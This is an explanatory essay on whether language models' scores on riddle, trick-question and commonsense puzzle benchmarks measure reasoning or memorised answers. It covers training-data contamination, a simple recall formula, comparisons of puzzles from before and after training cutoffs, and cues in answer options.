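# Whether Language Models' Scores on Riddles and Commonsense Puzzles Measure Reasoning or Memorised Answers

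## What riddle and puzzle tests ask, and how a model can get an answer right

Researchers often test reasoning in large language models with riddles, trick questions and commonsense puzzles. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict how a text continues. They answer a question by predicting the text that follows it. A test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Readers often take a high score as evidence that the model can reason.

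The puzzles are also on the web. *RiddleSense* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collected about 10,000 riddles with their answers from public riddle websites and turned them into a test of some 5,700 questions. *BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) built a similar test of trick questions, keeping 373 of more than ten thousand puzzles from public websites. A model that learned from those websites may already have the answers. Scores are no longer low. The best model that *RiddleSense* tested in 2021 got 68.8% of the riddles right, against 91.3% for people. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a different test, which offers no answer options. It is hard to find out how much of such a score comes from reasoning and how much from memory.

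### Four kinds of puzzle

A metaphor riddle describes a familiar thing in misleading terms and asks for its name. Lin and colleagues use the example "I have five fingers but I am not alive. What am I?" The answer is a glove. Folklorists call this form the true riddle. Kaivola-Bregenhøj (2017) writes in *Riddles and Humour* that its question contains both a hint at the answer and something to mislead the listener.

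In a trick question, or lateral-thinking puzzle, the obvious reading makes the situation look impossible. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle in which three girls share one umbrella on the walk to school and none of them gets wet. The explanation is that it is not raining. Jiang and colleagues contrast lateral thinking with "vertical" thinking, which moves step by step from what the solver knows. Common sense helps with the glove riddle but makes the umbrella puzzle harder, because it leads the solver to assume that it is raining.

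Logic puzzles need almost no knowledge of the world. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses a popular type called *knights and knaves*, set on an island where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says, "At least one of Ben and me is a knave." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and both would be knights, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight, her statement is true, and Ben is the knave.

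The last kind is the commonsense multiple-choice question. "What home entertainment equipment requires cable?" comes with five options: radio shack, substation, cabinet, television, desk. It is from *CommonsenseQA*, a test of 12,247 questions by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018). They took groups of concepts with the same relation to one source concept, and paid online workers to write a question for each concept that would distinguish it from the others in its group. They wanted to stop models from answering by word association alone.

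### Items, cutoffs and settings

An *item* is one puzzle in a test, together with its accepted answer. The *training data* are the texts a model learned from, and the *training cutoff* is the date after which its makers added no more texts. A puzzle first written after the cutoff cannot be in the data. Anthropic's documentation page *The next generation of Claude Models* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data and January 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge is most reliable. A tester worried about memorised answers needs the later date, because the data could include puzzles written up to then.

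Some tests ask for a *free answer*, in the model's own words, and others are *multiple choice*. Multiple choice is easy to mark. Jiang and colleagues chose it because trick questions can have several independent, correct explanations, and because free answers went badly in a small trial, where people scored 2.64 on a five-point scale and language models scored 2.62. But a model that guesses blindly will be right 20% of the time with five options and 25% with four. Guessing can also work on free-answer tests, since a knights-and-knaves puzzle with two islanders has only four possible solutions. Sharma and colleagues use free answers throughout, for puzzles from the forum Puzzling Stack Exchange, where the person who posts a puzzle marks which reply solved it.

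Many current models also have a *thinking mode*, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and this can change its score considerably. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 68.4% with thinking mode on and 54.6% with it off on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The gap was smaller on MMLU-Redux, which covers general academic knowledge, at 90.9% against 85.7%. A score on a puzzle test is therefore incomplete unless the tester states the setting. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models with thinking mode off.

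### Four routes to a correct answer

In another riddle from the same study, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The accepted explanation is that Friday is his horse's name. A model can reach this answer in at least four ways.

In **item recall**, the riddle and its answer appeared together in the training data, and the model gives the answer because it memorised that specific riddle. The details of the question matter only for identifying the riddle, so half of the text might be enough.

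In **template recall**, the model's training data does not include the Friday version but does include a similar puzzle. In one such puzzle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays a night and leaves on Sunday. In another, used by Jiang and colleagues, he arrives on Friday, stays two days and leaves on Wednesday, and the horse's name is Wednesday. The model gives the familiar answer with the day changed. The same method solves a puzzle that Jiang and colleagues wrote on this pattern, in which a pilot takes off from Los Angeles on a Tuesday, flies for two days and lands in Tokyo on a Tuesday, and the plane's name is Tuesday. Template recall therefore works on more puzzles than item recall, but it gives the wrong answer when a puzzle only looks like the old one. Fascendini and colleagues wrote a version without a trick to catch this error, in which the cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days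 and leaves on Monday.

A **surface cue** is a feature of the wording, format or answer options that points to the answer without the solver having to work out the puzzle. Suppose the riddle comes with options like those for the Wednesday version: his horse has that name; he spends the two days in bed; Friday and Saturday are holidays; none of the above. One option is much odder than the others, and a solver can pick it just because answers to riddles tend to be odd. How often each option is correct can also help. Jiang and colleagues made "none of the above" correct in 6% of items, so a solver that never chooses it and guesses among the other three will score about 31%, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

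**Inference from the content.** Jiang and colleagues analyse their version into premises, and the Friday version can be analysed the same way. The text gives three premises: the cowboy rides in on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday. The reader unconsciously adds two more, that Friday is a day of the week and that three days after a Friday is a Monday. These five premises cannot all be true. But nothing in the text says that Friday is a day, and a man can ride "on" a horse as well as "on" a date. If Friday is a horse, the contradiction disappears. Each wrong option rejects a premise that isn't causing the contradiction. For example, supposing that the cowboy spends his whole stay in bed doesn't explain how he leaves on a Friday.

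These routes all produce the same answer, "Friday is the horse's name", so a marker who sees only the answer cannot tell which route the model took. Asking for an explanation helps less than one would hope because, as Fascendini and colleagues point out, the web holds the reasoning behind well-known riddles as well as the solutions, so a model can memorise both. The routes also overlap. A model might recall that trick questions often depend on a name and then work out for itself which name matters, and it is not obvious whether that is template recall or inference. Most experiments can only show that one route contributed more than another.

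### From a high score to reasoning

People who read a high score as evidence of reasoning rely, usually without stating it, on an argument of this form:

1. The model's answers are correct.
2. The items need reasoning from anyone who has not met them before.
3. The model has not met them, or near copies of them.
4. No cue gives the answers away.
5. Therefore the model reasoned.

The third premise rules out both kinds of recall, and the fourth rules out surface cues. A model can also answer correctly by luck, but this matters little when its score is far above chance. If all four premises hold, there is strong reason to accept the conclusion, but the score is evidence only for the first premise.

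Authors of puzzle tests tend to defend the second. Sharma and colleagues, for example, write that puzzles need a mix of abilities "that is hard to obtain by pattern matching alone". That may well be right for a solver who comes to the puzzle fresh. It gives no protection against a solver who has seen the answer, so it cannot stand in for premise 3. (Their test does record when each puzzle appeared, which allows a partial check.)

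Premise 2 also doesn't hold equally for every kind of puzzle. The knights-and-knaves problem requires deduction unless the solver guesses. The premise is weaker for the question about cable. The word "cable" is associated with a substation about as readily as with a television, as the method of Talmor and colleagues should ensure, but "home entertainment" is associated with only one of the five options. Lin and colleagues used this question as their example of a superficial one, to show why they wanted riddles instead.

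A test has what psychologists call *construct validity* if it measures what its makers intend to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats this as the key requirement for tests of abstract abilities such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns that factors unrelated to the ability can influence the score, and that the test may leave out part of the ability. Memorised answers and surface cues are examples of the first problem. The second would remain even in a test with no leaks or cues, because a model that solved 500 riddles by inference would have shown only that it can reason about riddles. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that people understand "reasoning" as they would if it described another person, and so credit the model with related abilities that nobody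 tested.

### From a low score to its absence

The opposite inference, that a model cannot reason because it gets the items wrong, is just as common and no safer. It holds only if the model has the knowledge the items require, the model reads the questions as intended, and the marking is fair.

A solver can reason well and still be marked wrong, either because they lack the knowledge a riddle requires or because they give a valid answer other than the intended one. One of the Finnish riddles in Kaivola-Bregenhøj's article runs "Mindless, tongueless, tells the truth to all". The answer is a steelyard, an old weighing device with a sliding weight, and someone who has never heard of one will fail however well they reason. In a puzzle about three girls who stay dry under one umbrella, a solver might answer that the umbrella is big. Fascendini and colleagues accept this answer under the more lenient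 of their two marking schemes because it resolves the puzzle, but count it as an error under the stricter one, which allows only the intended answer.

Misreading the task is harder to spot. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a grammar study in which people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, whereas the models were given only the task. When another researcher put a few worked examples before the question, the models did as well as the people or better.

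Millière and Rathkopf's general point rests on a distinction from linguistics between *performance*, how well a system's behaviour meets some standard on a task, and *competence*, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats may do well without being competent, and a competent student may panic and do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction almost only to explain away language models' successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also uses it to explain failures as well as successes, and adds the example of a model that cannot reply in the format a test demands but may still assign the highest probability to the right completion.

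The same article gives two further causes of failure that apply to puzzles. One is too little computation. The article describes an experimental model that repeats an internal processing step as many times as the tester allows. The model was asked to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made mini lamps from glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. Only the number of steps changed, so a tester who stopped early would have recorded a lack of common sense when the model only needed more computation. Wrong answers in any puzzle test run with thinking mode off may likewise reflect too little computation.

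The other cause is interference. Researchers found that small networks trained on a type of arithmetic could have learned a general method while answers they had memorised earlier still interfered with it. This may not happen with riddles, but if it does, a model that gives a wrong answer from memory may still have had another way to answer.

### What a single score leaves open

A toy formula makes the problem with high scores concrete. Let *m* be the share of items that the model recalls, and *q* its accuracy on the remaining items. If recall always yields the correct answer, the overall score *A* is

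A = m + (1 − m)q

Now suppose that a model scores 85%. It may have recalled 40% of the items and solved three quarters of the others, since 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85. It may equally have recalled 70% and got only half of the others right, since 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85. The extremes fit as well:

| Share recalled (m) | Accuracy on the rest (q) | Score (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 40% | 75% | 85% |
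| 70% | 50% | 85% |
| 85% | 0% | 85% |

With one equation and two unknowns, a tester cannot determine *q* from *A* alone, however carefully *A* is measured. The tester also needs either an estimate of *m*, from a check on what the model has memorised, or a direct estimate of *q*, from items that cannot have been in its training data.

The assumption that recall always gives the right answer limits the formula. A website may carry a wrong answer, or one that differs from the answer key, and a memorised answer is useless once someone has changed the puzzle. If recall gives the right answer with probability *r*, the first term becomes *mr*. With *r* at 90% and 70% of items recalled, a score of 85% implies that the model got about 73% of the other items right, compared with 50% under the simple formula. When *m* is high, small changes in *r* greatly change *q*.

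*q* excludes only item recall, so it still includes right answers that come from template recall, surface cues and luck, and it doesn't measure reasoning alone. On a five-option test, a model will get half of the unfamiliar items right if it solves 37.5% of them and guesses blindly at the rest. The items that a model has memorised are probably the famous ones, which may be easier or harder than the obscure ones, so *q* may differ from the accuracy the model would have had on the whole test if it had memorised none of the items.

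### People memorise riddles too

An obvious objection is that all of this is also true of people. Most people who know that the horse's name is Friday know it because somebody told them. According to Kaivola-Bregenhøj, a person facing a true riddle can either spot the link between image and answer or already know the answer.

In some traditions, people seem to normally learn a riddle's answer rather than work it out. Kraft (1976), in *Toward an Ethnography of Hausa Riddling*, discusses folklorist Lee Haring's view that African riddling is "more like a catechism than a creative inquiry", with the answer learned together with the question. In one Hausa riddle from northern Nigeria, the speaker's father is inside the hut and his beard is outside. The answer is fire and smoke, which a listener is more likely to have learned than worked out. Kraft largely agreed with Haring but thought he overstated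 the case. Kraft gave a riddle he considered fairly difficult to a Hausa speaker, Abba Kano, who thought for a while and found the answer. As far as Kano could recall, he had never heard the riddle before.

That last detail applies premise 3 to a person, and it rests on one man's memory of not having heard something. The objection is right that recall threatens tests of people too, but this does not justify the inference from a model's score. Nobody takes a recited riddle as proof of a person's reasoning either, and careful experimenters try to remove such cases. Fascendini and colleagues dropped 8 of their 600 human trials because the participant already knew the item. If that count is about right, *m* was close to zero for their participants, whereas it could be almost anything for a model trained on the riddle websites.

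A better form of the objection is that schools and universities learn something about people from a few dozen exam questions, even though students could have memorised some of them, so the same questions should work for a model. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) answer in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

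They state the argument formally. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that assigns 1 to every string that is a valid use of the concept (such as a correct definition or a genuine example) and 0 to every other relevant string. Let *c* be the correct interpretation, *H* the set of interpretations that people can hold, and *L* the set that language models can hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any interpretation in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of *S* must be *c* itself. A person who passes the keystone has therefore understood the concept. But the definition refers only to *H*, so a model may hold an interpretation outside *H* that agrees with *c* on every question in *S* and differs from it elsewhere. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if *L* =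 *H*, though it is enough that *L* contains nothing outside *H*.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models depart from people in this way. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they judged whether a given example was genuine, their reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than chance, which means they got roughly 27% of these yes-or-no questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly answered that they did not.

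A definition is arguably a poor keystone, because a student can learn one by heart. Adding correctly answered application questions to the keystone improved the models' results on further questions only modestly. A more serious problem is that the paper reports no measured human score on the same tasks. Its argument requires that people who define a concept correctly can also apply it, but it supports this only with examples of mistakes that such people would supposedly not make. Some of the tasks, such as spotting psychological biases in posts from an internet forum, do not look easy. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about how far *L* differs from *H*, and they come from models that newer ones have replaced, though the formal condition does not depend on them.

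In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. It catches people who haven't heard it and assume that Friday is a day. A model that has stored the answer can pass without working out what "Friday" refers to. It might also give the same answer when the cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves three days later on Monday, a mistake that a person who understood the trick should not make.

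A model does not have to solve riddles as people do to count as reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with addition. A system with a general procedure for adding is competent even if no human adds that way, whereas a system that looks up sums in an enormous table of memorised answers is not, because it cannot answer when a sum is missing from the table. By this standard, a method counts as inference rather than item recall if it still works on puzzles whose answers the model has not stored.

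## Puzzles whose answers were in the training data

To apply that standard to a riddle test, a tester has to find out which answers a model has stored. Outsiders can rarely check the training data, because most companies with leading models keep it secret. The presence of a test's items, answers or close copies in a model's training data is usually called *contamination*. It takes several forms, and a check that detects one can miss another.

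### What the training data can hold

In the mildest form of contamination, the training data contains the question but not its answer. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on Japanese children's riddles from a public website that puts each answer on a separate page. A model that had learned only from the question page might recognise a riddle, or even recite it, and still not know the answer. On the 120 riddles that people also tried, ordinary models averaged 7.6% and models built for reasoning averaged 17.6%, while people averaged 52.9%. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that models relying on memorised riddles would have scored much higher. Newer models have replaced most of the ones they tested, but the result shows that models can't always recall the answer to a riddle that is on the web.

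A model can learn more from a page that gives the answer as well as the question, and the riddle websites used for *RiddleSense* have many such pages. A discussion of the solution is more useful still, because a model could also learn from it which tempting answers fail. Puzzling Stack Exchange, the forum that Sharma and colleagues drew on, has 69,546 replies and 264,562 comments on about 30,500 questions.

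The data may also contain many puzzles that resemble a test item without matching it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model trained on three school maths problems with one trained on ten thousand. The first model may need real reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may use something like "muscle memory". The paper calls this *task contamination* and treats leaked test items as a more severe case. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also defines contamination broadly, to include training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other. Practice on similar problems makes template recall possible, so it weakens the score as evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Some people will not want to call it contamination, since a student who has practised on ten thousand problems has learned something.

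Finally, puzzles can enter the training data after a model has learned from web text. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on example questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, they reward it for answers that a checking program or another model accepts. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how test questions leaked during fine-tuning affect the scores of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.5% on six maths and science tests. After training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the tests, it averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so a high score could come from either leaked tests or a large amount of clean training data.

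### Why famous riddles need no leak

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmark files leak into the next round of training data after people quickly copy them into other repositories, forums and derived datasets. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that they also leak through blog posts and teaching materials and that, at worst, developers include test items on purpose to raise their scores.

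A famous riddle can be in a model's training data even if every copy of the benchmark file has been removed, because the riddle was public long before anyone put it in a test and appears all over the web. For example, one puzzle that Sharma and colleagues used asks what is the beginning of eternity and the end of time and space. All nine of their models gave the correct answer, the letter E.

Keeping the test secret doesn't solve this either. Mizumoto and colleagues hold back 159 of their 201 riddles as a "blind" set, but this only hides which riddles they chose, since all 201 come from the same public website. They are preparing a new version with items from children's books that are not available online.

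### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items, which is possible only if the developers publish the data, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its model Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the far larger first-stage data. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the training texts closest to each test item, and judged, by hand or with another language model, whether each pair posed the same problem.

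At least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic-grid puzzles in the *ZebraLogic* test appeared word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for an Olmo model. The Olmo team had reported a score on this test and has since fixed the error. The model scored only 32.9% after reinforcement learning, though it would have scored at least 49.5% if it could recall every leaked answer. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the 4.5-point gain from this stage to the leaked puzzles, but an earlier stage with no copies of the test had raised the score by about 10 points. A match in the data therefore proves that the model was exposed to the puzzle, but not that it can recall the answer.

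Searching for shared wording takes less work, and developers have long used it to remove test items before training. OpenAI's 2020 filter for GPT-3, for instance, looked for shared runs of 13 words. But these filters miss most reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several of them and tested them on reworded copies of programming problems that they had found in Olmo's training data. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the copies.

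They also tested whether training on copies of some puzzles can raise a model's score on others. They chose the murder mysteries in a test called *MuSR* because they had found no copies of the test in Olmo's data. For half of the mysteries, they generated new stories with the same solution and nearly the same clues, and mixed these into ordinary training examples, at four copies of each mystery per 10,000 examples. Three models trained this way scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half of the mysteries than they did after the same training without copies. So even if a search finds no copy of an item, training on copies of similar items could still have raised the model's score on it.

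The size of this effect is uncertain. The rate of four in 10,000 comes from a programming test, and part of the difference for Olmo arose because the model without copies got worse during training. In a related experiment with *ZebraLogic*, reworded copies barely raised the score, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it.

### Asking a model to finish the riddle

When the training data are secret, a tester can look for signs of memorisation in the model's output instead. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. For the cowboy riddle, the prompt would be roughly "A cowboy rides into town". A model that continues with the Friday arrival, the three days and the Friday departure has very probably seen that text. Models were more often right about the riddles they had memorised by this measure.

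A model that can reproduce a riddle's wording may still not have been trained on the answer, which could have been on another page. Failure to reproduce the wording is even harder to interpret. A model trained on the version in which the cowboy arrives and leaves on Sunday will not reproduce the Friday version, even though its training data included the trick. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly object that string-matching tests are unlikely to detect exposure to reworded copies. The check can also wrongly suggest that a riddle was in the training data, because riddles are formulaic and a model may predict the next few words without having seen them. A tester can estimate how often this happens by running the same check on unpublished riddles.

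### Comparing puzzles from before and after the cutoff

If recall raises scores, a model should do worse on puzzles that appeared after its training cutoff. Sharma and colleagues designed *PUZZLING-BENCH* to allow this comparison. They took the 30,526 questions in the forum's public archive of 30 June 2026 and removed 2,694 that moderators had closed and 4,055 with no usable accepted answer. The remaining 23,777 puzzles run from May 2014 to June 2026, and each is listed with its posting date. Riddles make up 22.6% of them and mathematics puzzles 17.5%.

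The main scores come from 255 text-only puzzles with short answers. Sharma and colleagues drew 200 at random and added all 56 suitable puzzles posted on or after 1 May 2026, one of which was already in the sample. They chose that date because the developers of six of the nine models state a training cutoff of 30 April 2026 or earlier. The models received any hints the puzzle's author had posted, and a language model graded any answer that did not exactly match the reference.

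| Model | Stated cutoff | All 255 | 2020 or earlier (163 puzzles) | From May 2026 (56 puzzles) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | before May 2026 | 74.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | before May 2026 | 62.9% | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | before May 2026 | 60.7% | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | before May 2026 | 60.0% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 |
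| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 51.1% | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | before May 2026 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 47.8% | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | before May 2026 | 28.3% | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 |

Every model did worse on the new puzzles. But 56 puzzles is a small sample, and a different 56 would have given different scores. The *standard error* measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* puzzles right, it is

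SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* at one half, this gives √(0.25/56) = 0.067, or about 7 points, for the new puzzles and √(0.25/163) = 0.039, or about 4 points, for the old ones. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.067² + 0.039²) = 0.077, or about 8 points. By a common rule of thumb, a difference is more than noise if it exceeds twice its standard error, or 15.5 points here. Only Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and, by a small margin, Sonnet 5.5 dropped by more than that.

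Two of these three models, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, have training cutoffs too late for the comparison. Their developers give the cutoff as June 2026, as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5, so the "new" puzzles may have been in their training data too. Among the six models for which the puzzles were new, only Sonnet 5 shows a clear drop.

All nine models' scores dropped, but this could still be due to chance, because the models answered the same 56 puzzles and tend to fail on the same ones. If those puzzles happen to be hard, all nine scores will drop. When GPT-6.1 Sol failed a puzzle, Opus 5.5 failed it 73% of the time, compared with 28% over all the puzzles in that analysis.

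The newer puzzles may well be harder, perhaps because the forum's regulars have used up the easy ideas or now aim for puzzles that chatbots can't solve. In a separate, larger run, Sonnet 5 got 52.6% of 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024. All of these predate its cutoff, so a simple split into seen and unseen puzzles cannot explain the fall. Either the later puzzles were harder or the older ones had more time to spread across the web. A puzzle can also be older than its posting date, as the riddle about the letter E shows. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate exposure from difficulty, and present the comparison as a diagnostic that later archives will make more precise.

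They also point out that weaker models tended to drop further, and suggest that training exposure may have inflated those models' scores on old puzzles. The formula A = m + (1 − m)q, where *m* is the share of items recalled and *q* the accuracy on the rest, suggests some caution here. If the new puzzles measure *q* and are no harder than the old ones, the drop is

A − q = m(1 − q)

Recall raises a model's score less when *q* is high, because the model would have solved most of the recalled puzzles anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol's drop of 10.0 points corresponds to an *m* of 0.100/0.333, or 30%, and Sonnet 5's drop of 18.4 points to 0.184/0.635, or 29%. The two models could therefore have memorised the same share of the old puzzles despite very different drops. Neither figure is a usable estimate, though, since the noise in GPT-6.1 Sol's drop alone is consistent with an *m* anywhere from zero to about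 three quarters.

Other collections of dated puzzles also have few new items. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) uses puzzles from the Sunday Puzzle, a weekly feature on the American radio network NPR, and says it is quite likely that models had trained on the transcripts. Scores on puzzles from before and after December 2024 did not differ significantly (p = 0.129). But a weekly puzzle adds only about 52 items a year, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found too few new puzzles from the programme to use, and substituted 19 home-made ones in the same style.

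Even with more items, finding no drop in scores after a model's training cutoff would not prove that the sources stayed out of the training data, because a new wording may keep a model from using what it has memorised. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models did no worse on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average they did 2.2 points better. Exposure cannot explain that rise, so the problems had probably become easier. Zhang and colleagues then blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. Scores on this task fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 5.3 points for the six models tested. Most riddle tests keep the original wording, which makes recall easier.

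### Comparing old riddles with newly written ones

A tester can write new puzzles instead of waiting for them to appear. MERA's *Riddles*, part of a Russian benchmark for language models, has two sets of 500 riddles. The open set contains classic riddles from books, old children's magazines and entertainment websites. For the closed set, the team wrote new riddles that follow the same textual patterns and kept them off the internet. A typical riddle is "Earrings for simpletons". The answer is noodles, because the Russian idiom for deceiving people is "to hang noodles on their ears".

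The AI Alliance launched the current version of the benchmark in September 2026 and made all twelve of its tests private to reduce contamination (AI Alliance, 2026). Only the closed riddles count towards the leaderboard, while MERA keeps the open ones for optional diagnosis. A leaderboard score therefore estimates *q* and does not measure how much a model gains from recall on the classic riddles.

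*Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares existing and newly written *xiehouyu*, two-part Chinese sayings whose first part works as a riddle. One begins "Confucius moves house". Confucius, a scholar, has nothing but books to move, and "book" and "lose" are both pronounced *shū*, so the intended meaning is "nothing but losing". Hu and colleagues took existing sayings of this punning type from a dictionary and had linguistics students write new ones, of which 243 passed a review. Models and more than 100 native speakers chose the intended meaning from four options.

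The fairest comparison is between the new sayings and the 288 old ones that the native speakers rated as unfamiliar. People got 71.5% of those old sayings right and 68.6% of the new ones, so the two groups seem about equally hard for someone who must work them out. *PUZZLING-BENCH* has no similar check with people. The table shows five of the twelve leading models and 1 − q, the largest gap that recall could produce.

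| Solver | Old, unfamiliar | New | Gap in points | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 68.6% | 2.9 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MiniMax-m2.5 | 83.7% | 45.0% | 38.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 72.3% | 7.9 | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% | 1.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% | −0.2 | 7.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's gap is more than nine times its standard error and would mean, by the formula, that the model recalled 88% of the old sayings. All six Chinese models had gaps of at least 13.7 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to larger collections of Chinese training text. These models also wrote 41% more text, on average, for the new sayings than for the unfamiliar old ones, as one would expect if they were recalling many of the old answers. The six American models wrote only 2% more, and their gaps were smaller. GPT-5.2's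 gap is about twice its standard error.

A large gap between scores on the old and new sayings is much stronger evidence of recall than the forum puzzles provide. Hu and colleagues call the gap a *lower bound* on memorisation, because a model that has memorised the old sayings and can also solve new ones will show hardly any gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.6% on the new sayings, so memorising half of the old ones would have gained it only 3.7 points, too little to distinguish from noise in a sample of this size. Its score on the new sayings, 24 points above the human score, is more informative than the gap.

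Even that number may partly reflect recall of existing sayings. The students based most of the new sayings on existing ones and reused their puns. In one original, a nephew holds up a lantern to light the way for his uncle (*jiù*), which sounds like "same as before" because *jiù* also means "old". In the new version, he holds a shield to guard his uncle, which sounds like "clinging to old ways". A model that has memorised the lantern saying already has the pun and only has to work out how the shield changes the meaning.

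## Cues that give the answer away without the puzzle

Hu and colleagues gave solvers four possible meanings for each saying. Answer options like these can contain surface cues, such as when the right option is the odd one out. One school science question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed only these options to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It picked the engine, noting that the other items belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the right answer.

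The right option may also be longer or better written than the others, or the wrong ones may be too silly to choose. Other cues link an option to a word in the question. A riddle in *RiddleSense* runs "If you take off my skin, I will not cry, but you will", with the options grape, onion, package, plant and body. A solver who merely associates crying with onions will get it right. (Skin suggests a body, which is what the best model in that study chose.)

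### Hiding part of the puzzle

In a *partial-input test*, the tester hides part of each item, such as the question, the options or a picture, and measures how accurately solvers still answer. If they need the hidden part, their accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

Suppose a model sees only the options of 100 four-option riddles and gets 40 right, where blind guessing would give about 25. The standard error of a guesser's score on 100 items is 4.3 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, the options must contain information about the answer. Let *s* be the share of riddles that cues give away, and suppose the model guesses on the rest. Then

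s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.40

and *s* is 0.20. Cues give away 20 riddles, and lucky guesses supply the other 20 correct answers.

Now suppose the model scores 85% when it can read the riddles, compared with 40% when it can't. It got at least 45 riddles right with the question and wrong without it, so the question probably helped with most of these, though perhaps only by triggering a memorised answer. Reasoning could account for more than 45 points, because the model may solve the 20 giveaway riddles properly once it can read them, in which case the cues added nothing to its score.

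A score of 25% with the questions hidden would not show that the test is free of cues. Some cues may be links between words in the question and words in the options, such as "crying" and "onions", and hiding the question hides those too. A weak model may also miss cues that a stronger one would find.

### Wrong options in riddle tests

Lin and colleagues took care to make the wrong options in *RiddleSense* plausible. They started from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday concepts joined by relations such as "is a" or "has property". For each riddle, they collected concepts within two links of the answer and directly linked to the concepts in the question, then removed those too close to the answer in meaning or too far from it. At least three online workers per riddle picked the best candidates, and the researchers kept those that two or more had picked. Other workers then wrote at least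 one more wrong option.

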